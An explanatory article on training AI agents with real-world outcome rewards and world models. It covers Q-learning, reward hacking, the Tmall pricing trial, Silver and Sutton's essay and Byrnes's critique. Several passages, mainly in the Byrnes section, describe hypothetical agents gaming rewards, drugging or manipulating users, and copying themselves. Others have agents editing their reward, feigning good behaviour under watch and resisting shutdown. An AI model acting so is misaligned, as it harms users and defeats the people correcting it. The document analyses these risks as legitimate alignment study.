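# Training AI agents on real-world outcomes and in world models: profit, exam results, energy use and other signals as rewards

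## Reinforcement learning, rewards and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after acting. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games, to control robots and, since 2022, to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The learning system, called an agent, observes, acts and receives the consequences over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way for language models that browse the web, run code and adapt to the feedback.

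What an agent learns depends heavily on where its reward comes from. The reward can be based on people's opinions of an action or on measurements of its results, such as profit, exam marks or energy use. These measurements are often slow and expensive to collect, so some developers let the agent practise in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of actions.

### An agent that sets prices

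Suppose a small shop sells jars of honey that cost the owner £4 each, and software sets the price every morning. The *state* is the information the software has when it sets the price: yesterday's price and sales, the stock, the day of the week, and the price at the supermarket down the road. The *action* is the price it picks. The *reward*, which comes in the evening, could be the day's profit on honey. The next morning there is a new state. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to prices. It can be a lookup table, but nowadays it is usually a neural network.

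In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let agents set live prices for thousands of products on Tmall, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The state consisted of figures on price, sales, visitor traffic and competing products. The agent's action, taken once a day, was to choose a price between the product's recent low and high.

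The price that earns most today can cost money later. Suppose a honey sale brings £60 today but only £20 on each of the next two days, because the regulars have filled their cupboards, while a steady price brings £40 on all three days. To compare the two, reinforcement learning adds the rewards up into a *return*. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), defines it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*:

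$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At $\gamma = 0$ only today's reward counts, and the sale earns £60 against £40 for the steady price. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the steady price is better, with a discounted total of £108.40 against £94.20 for the sale. The steady price becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.62, so whoever chooses the discount rate also chooses part of the goal.

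The return is only known afterwards. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. A day can therefore have a poor reward and a high value. In the Tmall trial, an agent priced a group of luxury goods below cost on one day late in a clearance season and took a loss, but did well enough on the remaining days that Liu and colleagues judged the total good. One day in one season can't show that the loss caused the later results, but an agent that considered only the day's reward would have no reason to take the loss.

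One of the methods in that trial, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the return for each pair of state and action. A single update in the honey shop goes like this. It is a rainy Monday with a full shelf, and the estimate for charging £8 stands at £300. The agent charges £8 and makes £30. On Tuesday morning it looks up the best price for the new state, which has an estimate of £320. Discounted by 0.9, that is worth £288, so Monday's choice now looks worth 30 + 288 = £318, or £18 more than the old estimate. One Monday proves little, so the agent moves the estimate only a fraction of the way. With a step size of 0.1 it goes up by £1.80, to £301.80. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$:

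$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent learned that £8 was the right price without being told. In this simple form, information about later profit travels back only one day per update, so a price cut that raises profit after two weeks needs many repetitions before its estimate reflects that. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called *credit assignment*. The agent also has to explore. The textbook's *Introduction* points out that a learner must sometimes try actions it doesn't currently rate best, since otherwise it would never find better ones. Exploring is harmless in a game, but in a shop it loses sales.

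When there are many possible states, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable if high returns followed them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward is typically zero until the response ends, and nearly everyone sets $\gamma$ to 1.

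### Four sources of reward

The owner could rate the prices herself by comparing two price lists for next week and picking the one she prefers. This is quick, and she can consider things the till doesn't record, such as whether the regulars would feel cheated. But her rating is a *prejudgement*, made before any customer has seen the list. If she is sure that nobody will pay £9 for honey, the agent will learn to avoid that price even if she is wrong. Some developers have a language model do the rating instead. This is cheaper but still a prejudgement, and Yang and colleagues list biases that it introduces, such as favouring longer answers.

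An automatic check compares an answer with a fixed rule. In mathematics, a program can compare a result with the known solution or verify a proof step by step. In software, it can run tests on the code. In the shop, it can confirm that the price list covers every product and adds the right tax. Such checks are fast and leave little room for opinion. But the owner cares most about what price customers will pay, and these checks can't help with that because no fixed rule contains the answer.

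The agent needs the sales records from the till for that. Sutton and his fellow researcher David Silver argue for what they call *grounded* rewards, which come from measured consequences of the agent's actions. Reports from the people affected count too, so a customer's opinion of the honey a week after buying it is a grounded reward, but the owner's opinion of a price list is not.

Designers who use real-world outcomes as rewards still have to choose how to measure them. On Tmall, visitor numbers varied so much that they could hide any effect of price on revenue, so Liu and colleagues divided revenue by the number of visitors. That worked for luxury goods, where revenue per visitor rose as prices fell (a correlation of −0.57). For everyday goods the correlation was 0.15, too weak to rely on for stable training, so they rewarded the *change* in revenue per visitor instead.

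The last option is a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict any of these signals and then replaces the real one during training. With preference ratings, developers typically fit the network so that a larger gap between two options' scores means a higher probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The owner rates a few thousand pairs, and the agent can then receive millions of rewards without further ratings from her. Developers can also train a reward model on past profits.

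Reward models lose accuracy away from their training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental problem that reward models can generalise badly even when every training label is correct. A network trained only on honey priced at £6 to £9 will still output a profit for honey at £30. So "trained on profit" can mean that the agent's rewards were real profits or predictions from a network fitted to real profits, and the second is considerably weaker.

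### Proxies and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, an agent rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them but lose the game. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same bonus items and never finished the race.

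Proxy rewards usually look sensible when someone picks them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reflects this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some ordinary way of behaving. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation. For a honey seller, the number of jars sold tracks profit fairly well while a jar costs around £8, but an agent rewarded for each jar sold will find that it can sell more by cutting the price to a penny, even though the seller then loses money.

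Human managers did something similar in the Tmall trial. During a 15-day clearance of luxury goods, their prices raised revenue per visitor from 0.04 to 0.16 on a rescaled measure, but profit per visitor fell from 0.06 to −0.04 because they had priced goods below cost. In the group priced by an agent trained on profit per visitor, revenue rose to 0.22 and profit to 0.16. Training an agent on revenue would have rewarded the managers' pricing.

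*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a useful classification of bad proxies into three types. A shop that counted both margin and sales volume but gave volume too much weight would be *misweighting*. An *ontological* error would be measuring the wrong thing, such as people through the door instead of purchases. A *scope* error would be measuring the right thing over too small a range, such as this month's profit when the owner wants the shop to last for decades.

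How bad does a proxy have to be before it becomes dangerous? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If only the attic earns a reward, then cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms, which is the wrong way round. If the attic and the bedroom both earn rewards, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen. That is a lucky case. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, the only pairs of rewards that escape are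 those that rank every policy identically and those where one reward is constant.

The theorem concerns whether any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Training may never make such a change, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. The theorem does show that a slightly simplified reward is not automatically safe to optimise without limit. This also applies to rewards taken from real-world outcomes, since this month's profit is still a proxy even though it is measured directly.

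### Trained on, told to pursue, judged by

The owner of the honey shop could use profit in three ways, which reports about AI agents often fail to distinguish. She can *train* the agent on profit, so that each day's figure changes its policy. If the agent is a language model, she can *instruct* it to make a profit. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any skill it shows came from earlier training on something else. Or she can *evaluate* the agent by its profit at the end of the year, whether or not the agent ever received that figure.

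*RetailBench* (2026) tests language models by having them run a simulated supermarket. The agents are told to keep the store open and improve sales, profit and net worth, and the benchmark scores them on such results. Because it evaluates agents rather than training them, a poor score is little evidence of what training on profit would achieve. Even a single study can use different measures for training and evaluation. In their tests on recorded data, Liu and colleagues rewarded the agent for the change in revenue per visitor since the previous day. They judged the live trial by the change since the same time a year earlier, which they state was not used as a reward.

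### World models

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model compactly as a learned function

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The hats mark predictions, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. In the shop, given a rainy Monday, a full shelf and a price of £8, it predicts Monday's profit and how Tuesday will start. A reward model would predict only the profit. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, warns that people use the term "world model" inconsistently, sometimes for any internal representation that captures regularities. For training agents, the relevant sense is the narrower one of a simulator that responds to actions.

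An agent can use such a model to plan. Before opening time it tries out £7, £8 and £9 in the model, compares the predicted results for the week, and charges whichever price did best. It can also practise on *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of its own actions and the consequences the model predicts, and learn from them as if they had happened. Simulating a thousand years of honey sales takes some computing time but doesn't risk losing real customers. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes using one learned simulator both to improve a policy through imagined rollouts and to score candidate actions when the agent is choosing between them.

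The third use is to supply the reward, since an imagined day produces no real sales to measure. MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, uses a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing the board. Zidan and colleagues credit it with superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Oh stresses the advantage of keeping the reward separate from the rest of the model. If the owner decides to clear her stock instead of maximising profit, she can keep the part that predicts customers and change only the reward.

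*Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (2025) uses past sales of real products to fit a demand model for each one, then trains pricing agents against the models' predictions. The reward is the predicted profit, optionally minus a penalty for large price changes.

This training works only if the model's predictions are accurate for the actions the agent tries. If the demand model wrongly predicts that twelve jars will sell at £30, the agent will learn to charge £30, and the predicted income will never arrive. This is *model exploitation*, behaviour that scores well only because the world model is wrong. In reward hacking, by contrast, the shop does receive the money, but earning it that way doesn't serve the owner's purpose. An agent that practises on predicted values of a proxy is at risk of both.

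A *hand-written simulator* does the same job using rules written by people, such as a rule that each 10% price increase drives away 15% of customers. It is limited to what those people thought of, but when it goes wrong they can usually trace the error to a parameter or a missing mechanism. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that in a learned model the error is spread across the network's weights. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that a learned simulator can reproduce only what its data covers, though it can be reset and replayed like a written one. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) finds that world models are weakest at obeying physical law and at reporting their state in structured form, which in a shop would mean giving the exact number of jars left. The two kinds of simulator can overlap, as in *RetailBench*, where the supermarket is a written simulator built from the sales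 data of a real grocery chain.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about agents and outcomes rest on quite different kinds of support.

| Evidence | In the honey shop | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and theory | A proof that jars sold and profit rank some policies in opposite order | What can or must happen if the assumptions hold | How often it happens in practice |
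| Simulation | The agent sells to simulated customers for a thousand years | Whether a method can learn the task, and which of two methods learns it better | Whether real customers behave like that |
| Recorded outcomes | A new policy meets last year's sales book | How well predictions fit past events | Prices the owner never charged |
| Field trial | The agent and the owner set prices in randomly chosen weeks | The effect against that alternative, in that place and period | Other shops, later years, unmeasured harm |
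| Observation of a deployed system | The agent has run the shop for a year | That it functions outside a study, and how it fails | What would have happened without it |

Some tests don't fit neatly into one row of the table. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists trials of simulator-trained policies in the real setting, in a scaled-down version of it, and in another simulation. Success in a second simulator shows that the policy does not depend on the quirks of the first, but it is still evidence from simulation.

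The Tmall work used two of these kinds of evidence in turn. No simulator of the market existed, and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, learning from scratch on live prices would have lost money. So Liu and colleagues began with about 2.4 million daily records of everyday products, training on 59 days and testing on the 60th. They counted a recorded reward only where the recorded price was close to the agent's choice, so the test had no data on unusual prices.

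In the field trial that followed, Liu and colleagues could not randomise customers because, they say, the law forbids showing different customers different prices at the same time. Instead, they compared 1,000 everyday products priced by the agent with 3,000 similar ones priced by human managers. Over 30 days, the year-on-year gain in revenue per visitor was about five times as large for the agent's products. However, the managers usually set a price at the start of the month and revisited only products that sold below expectations, while the agent could change its prices daily. The trial did not test a simple rule that also repriced daily, so some of the advantage may come from more frequent price changes rather than from what the agent had learned.

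## The case for rewards taken from the world, and the case against

The Tmall agent was rewarded according to what shoppers bought rather than managers' opinions of its prices. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI agents in general should learn this way. Sutton co-wrote the textbook quoted earlier, and Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The essay, a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, contains no new experiments, so it relies on argument and the results of earlier systems.

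### From human data to measured consequences

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human data is running out. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data that could still improve a strong model, and some of the most valuable knowledge, such as theorems nobody has proved, was never in it.
2. Further progress needs data that improves as the agent improves. An agent can generate such data by acting and observing what happens.
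3. An agent that learns from its own actions needs rewards. If these are prejudgements, the agent can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue.
4. The world is full of signals that measure consequences, including costs, exam results, energy use and profit.
5. Therefore, agents that go far beyond human knowledge will have to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences.

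A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results. Silver and Sutton suggest using measured carbon dioxide levels to reward an agent that aims to reduce global warming, and properties such as tensile strength (how hard you can pull on something before it breaks) to reward one that designs stronger materials. Agents have much more influence over some of these signals than others. A pupil's exam result depends partly on the tutor, but billions of people affect the carbon dioxide level. The tensile strength in their example comes from a materials simulator, so it is a prediction and only as reliable as the simulator.

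People can still contribute to this scheme by reporting results, such as whether a cake was tasty or how bad their headache is.

The claim about raters is the most persuasive part of the argument. The honey seller who is sure that nobody will pay £9 does prevent her agent from learning otherwise. But raters limit the agent to what they can recognise as good, which is often more than they could have come up with. She might see at once that a discount scheme is clever even though she would never have thought of it. Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton make the stronger claim that training centred on human judgement keeps agents from going beyond existing human knowledge. That doesn't follow from the point about undervalued strategies.

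They also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurements. Their best evidence concerns the second premise. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that an agent can produce far more data from its own experience than the human data it started with.

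Success with a proof checker is weaker evidence for rewards from the world, because the checker applies a fixed rule and its result is never in doubt. The same is true of most of the other successes Silver and Sutton list, such as chess, Go, poker and video games, although the list also includes the cooling of data centres. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. They predict that agents that use computers and reason in language will do so.

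### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 Silver and Sutton published *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. They reasoned that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complex environment. For example, an agent trying to sell as much honey as possible over ten years would need to understand customers, negotiate with beekeepers and notice when a competitor was about to open next door.

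Silver and Sutton use the hypothesis to suggest that a single measured signal might be enough to produce broad ability, if an agent optimised it very effectively. That condition makes the idea hard to test. If an agent trained on profit becomes good only at pricing, a supporter can always reply that it didn't optimise hard enough or that the shop was too simple. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on the hypothesis, though, because measured rewards could make an agent better at pricing than its human raters even if it learned nothing else.

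An older assumption, the reward hypothesis, matters more to the proposal. It holds that all goals can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of whom work at Google DeepMind, call it one of three "dogmas" and ask whether it belongs among the field's foundations. If some goals can't be expressed as a single number, no choice of measurements will capture them. For example, the shop's owner may want to make money and never cheat a regular customer, and may not accept any trade-off between the two.

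### Two-level reward adjustment

A single fixed signal wouldn't suit a general assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch what they call bi-level optimisation, where user feedback tunes the reward function while the agent optimises measured signals.

In their fitness example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in this request and data from the user's devices, and outputs the reward. Suppose it starts by giving one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep. The agent tries different advice. Long evening walks bring the user to 15,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, for 21 points. Shorter walks at lunchtime bring 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for 17 points. So the agent learns to recommend evening walks.

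After two weeks the user reports feeling worn out. This feedback changes the reward function, which now gives only 0.3 points per thousand steps. Evening walks are worth 10.5 points and lunchtime walks 10.7. The agent keeps learning from the daily measurements and switches to recommending lunchtime walks without being told to.

Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple version with weighted signals would be

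$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t}\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the measurement of signal $i$ at time $t$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $F$ is how satisfied the user is with the results of the policy. On the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most under the current weights. On the upper level, the user's feedback moves the weights. The appeal is that measurements arrive all day while the user only has to say something now and then, so a little human data can direct a lot of learning.

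In their other example, a user wants to learn Spanish and the reward is the user's exam results. Feedback could reveal that the user mainly wanted to talk to relatives in Seville but was mostly learning verb tables. But feedback can also make the reward worse. Pupils may be happiest with a tutor who sets easy exercises, in which case the upper level would steer the agent away from teaching them much.

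In a second interpretation of the scheme, given in a footnote, user feedback is the agent's one overall objective, and the weighted signals are an intermediate reward built to serve it. The difference matters for safety because in the first version the agent tries to improve the user's steps and sleep while a separate process handles the feedback, but in the second the agent gains directly from anything that makes the feedback more positive, whether good advice or pressure on the user.

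### Three safety claims and the risks

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, so the agents would have to be very trustworthy. Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also mention job losses. They set three possible benefits against these concerns.

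The first is adaptation. A fixed system can become unsuitable when the world changes, for example in a pandemic or when hardware breaks, while an agent that keeps learning can adjust. Silver and Sutton add that such an agent could notice when it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. But it will only do so if distress lowers its reward, or if somebody changes the reward in response.

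Silver and Sutton's second claim is that people can often correct a bad reward function step by step, because the function can learn from feedback. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment (an AI's goals matching what people want).

The third claim is that physical experience takes time. A drug designed by an AI still has to go through patient trials, which can't be finished overnight, and this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. The limit would be weaker for agents that write software or trade online, where results come back quickly, and for agents that practise in a world model, as the essay recommends.

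### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's essay. He works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents that plan with a learned model, and he expects the most powerful future AIs to be of this kind. But he rejects the idea that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents do what users want.

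Byrnes starts with reward hacking, which he calls specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent could score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. A very capable agent could force the user to exercise all day and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward is the user's Spanish exam results in five years' time, the agent could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then use the money to pay tutors or bribe the examiner. *Reward is enough* rests on the same observation, that a simple goal can call for a wide range of skills, but Byrnes points out that nobody wants the agent to use some of those skills.

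The other half of his argument would apply even if someone wrote a perfect reward function. The reward arrives only after an agent acts, so the agent has to judge a new plan with its value function, which was fitted to past rewards and may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. The next reward normally corrects such an error, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. Researchers call this problem *goal misgeneralisation*. Byrnes illustrates it with people who avoid an addictive drug. Their brains would register the drug as highly rewarding, but they judge taking it to be a bad plan, so they never experience that reward. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that block the drug's effect, which is a way of editing their own reward function. He approves of this in people, but it would make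 an artificial agent very hard to predict.

Byrnes credits what he calls the usual debugging loop for how well reinforcement learning works despite these problems. Developers train an agent and watch it. If it misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. They could fix the boat that went round in circles collecting bonus items this way. He expects the loop to keep working for quite a while, and to keep producing impressive demonstrations and profits.

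He argues that it fails once an agent plans well enough to take the developers into account. If they would switch it off for pursuing the wrong goal, the agent could plan around that as it would around any other obstacle, behaving well while they watch and gathering resources in the meantime. There may be warning signs first, such as a clumsy attempt to hide something, but he fears that developers would train those away and think they had solved the problem.

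This argument is hard to test. If it is right, agents will look fine until they are dangerous, so good behaviour in current agents is not evidence for or against it. But the argument holds only if the agent has the wrong goals, plans far ahead and is able to resist, and researchers can look for each of these separately.

Byrnes applies it only to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He regards a chatbot's friendliness as some evidence that it is well-behaved, because language models pick up much of their behaviour by imitating human text. An agent that learned everything from rewards would not have imitated people in this way, and its kindness might only be a strategy that had earned it rewards so far.

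### Can the reward be corrected in time?

Silver and Sutton reply to such stories that somebody would notice and change the reward. In a well-known thought experiment they discuss, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. They argue that under their scheme, signs of human concern would modify the reward long before that. On a DeepMind podcast, in a passage that Byrnes reproduces, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would choose a different combination of signals as soon as the paperclips began to cause distress. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

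For something like the walking coach, this seems right. It can only give advice, bad advice does limited damage, and users can easily tell when they are tired. The scheme in effect automates debugging, with the user in the developers' place, so it has the same weak points as ordinary debugging. The user has to notice the harm while it is still reversible, the feedback has to be honest, and the agent must be unable to block the correction. An agent that foresees that complaints will change its goals may have a reason to prevent the complaints.

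Byrnes also objects to the scheme itself. As he understands it, though he admits that the description is vague, a small learning system with something like a "good" and a "bad" button chooses the weights on perhaps a hundred real-world signals. He argues that a clever way of choosing doesn't help if every combination of those signals would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He thinks making the user's feedback the overall objective doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent could then gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving better feedback.

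Byrnes supports the claim that every option is bad with examples and an offer to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down, but these don't prove it. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives the claim some support, but it doesn't show that gaming a reward would lead to disaster rather than a slightly worse fitness plan. How bad the worst option is depends on what the agent can do. For a program that can only recommend walks, many combinations may be harmless. Byrnes has in mind an agent that can plan better than the people supervising it, which makes the promise of correcting it in time much less convincing.

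Byrnes thinks that rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might remove the motive for elaborate schemes. However, it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main attraction of their approach. He notes that other DeepMind researchers, working on a training method called MONA, want to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton hope for them.

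In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton also questioned the fear of threatening AIs, saying that "they don't even exist yet" and asking whether the threat came from them or from us. Byrnes replies that the essay itself makes many predictions about agents that don't exist yet, and that people can reason in the same way about what such agents will want.

### What readers replied

The longest exchange in the comments under Byrnes's post is about whether reward hacking might limit how capable these agents become. One reader pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, reached superhuman strength in games whose rules leave nothing to hack. In open-ended work, by contrast, a company that used a million AI researchers might get papers that look good but don't withstand scrutiny, or code that passes its tests but doesn't run. If each fix only led to a new hack, progress would stall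 until someone solved the underlying problem, and that solution might also help with safety.

Byrnes answered that a simple trick gets round this. A person gets a reward button, with instructions not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward only after the money had been in the bank for a while and the owner had checked where it came from. The reward is rare and late, but he expects agents will have to learn from rare rewards anyway before they match people in general. The reader objected that putting a person in the loop destroys most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the agent would still do all of the work, and that a person can judge the result without knowing how to produce it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

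This is a strong point in favour of using measured outcomes to make agents useful, but it does little for safety. Byrnes says the method works only until the agent can seize the button. He also thinks it would fail for alignment research, where the owner has to judge arguments instead of checking a bank balance, and where experts have disagreed for years. The reader thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and the discussion ended there.

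Another reader expected patches to work in every case that developers test, and then to fail at some higher level of ability. On this view, the timing matters because an early failure would force companies to invest in safety. The dangerous case is that the patches fail after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate alignment research. Someone else doubted that companies would learn from early failures at all, given their record so far.

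### Learning from more than reward

A different objection is that reward is only a small part of what experience teaches. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 post, makes this objection but otherwise agrees with the essay that agents should learn from experience. In the honey shop, a day's profit is one number. If a customer mentions that her last jar had crystallised and that she now buys from the supermarket, the agent could learn from one sentence what might take it months to work out from sales.

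Silver and Sutton have a partial answer, because their agents would also build a world model. The model learns by comparing its predictions with what happens, so it can learn from every observation, with or without a reward. Their health assistant, for example, would predict what the user will say next. Reward then has the narrower role of shaping what the agent tries to achieve, while observation and language can teach it how the world works. Byrnes illustrates this division with a man queueing for ice cream. Someone who sees him learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but only wants to join the queue if they already like ice cream. Learning more about the world would not fix a bad reward, and would make the agent better at pursuing it.

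Sutton responded to a version of this objection in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The interviewers said that people learn mathematics and rocket science at school and don't have to rediscover them. Sutton agreed that language and learning from others are extremely important. But he said that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, and that even there nobody tells a pupil how to move each muscle to pronounce "Paris". His former student Khurram Javed added that contact with human culture would be part of an agent's experience. Both criticize today's language models because they stop learning once people start to use them, but neither objects to giving an agent prior knowledge.

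### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both authors now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and heads London-based Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated mission is to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round (a start-up's first major investment) ever in Europe. The funding shows that investors believe in Silver, but it isn't evidence that the method works. By September the company had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's.

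Sequoia Capital, one of those investors, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes further than the essay, in which AlphaProof began with human proofs. Byrnes worries most about this kind of agent, since it would have no human text from which to learn decent behaviour.

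Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with Javed in July 2026. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company. Sutton wrote in his announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience" and that current deep learning needs fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's website describes algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data. The company eventually wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that current memory chips make such an agent impossible, but that it might be feasible in five to ten years.

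Catastrophic forgetting is a technical obstacle for agents that learn from one stream of experience. If a neural network adjusts all its weights after each new example, it tends to lose what it learned before. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, proposes that every weight should have its own step size and that the system should learn these step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so one unusual Monday in the honey shop would change only a few weights.

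Sutton and Javed's *big world hypothesis* explains why this continual learning is needed. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Two equally complex minds can't fully model each other, let alone everything else. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep revising them for whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton concludes that developers can't replace real experience with synthetic data, because any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world. As an example, he told his interviewers that no program can generate data on what they were thinking at that moment.

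The interviewers brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to build such a simulator and keep correcting it against reality. He would rather the agent did this itself. So he and Sutton accept world models, as long as the agent learns its own and keeps correcting it. Sutton said that no one in the field has yet built an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero, which Silver helped to develop, did this in board games, and Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered itself.

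The hypothesis makes it plausible that no simulator can prepare an agent for everything, but the cars suggest that some are good enough for particular jobs. Silver's company seems to be relying on this. Sequoia Capital says the company's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds much more like a designed training environment than the open world Sutton has in mind. This disagreement also affects the claim that physical experience will slow AI down. If Sutton is right, agents will have to wait for real harvests and drug trials, but if they can learn most of what they need in a built world, they can gain experience as fast as their computers run.

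## Why real-world outcomes are hard to learn from

Delay is only one of the difficulties of learning from real harvests and drug trials. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles that make reinforcement learning harder in real systems than in simulators. Three are engineering problems: choosing among huge numbers of actions, responding fast enough for a live system, and explaining the policy to the people who run it. The other six affect almost any agent that learns from measured outcomes. The agent may have only old records or a few trials to learn from, and it must not break anything while learning. It sees only part of a changing world, its reward may be vague or have several parts, and results may arrive late.

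A year later, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) built these challenges into simulated control tasks so that researchers could test algorithms against them. Both papers predate today's language-model agents, for which delay is often an even bigger problem.

### Delay and credit assignment

Suppose the honey shop's agent is now a language model that negotiates with a hotel over dozens of emails. Its only reward is 1 if the hotel places an order and 0 if it doesn't. A popular training method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, then gives every step of attempt $i$ the same credit:

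$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, every step in those two gets a credit of +1.73 and every step in the other six gets −0.58. Training therefore makes a pointless email more likely if the negotiation succeeded, and an excellent one less likely if it failed. These errors average out over enough attempts, but long tasks need many. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

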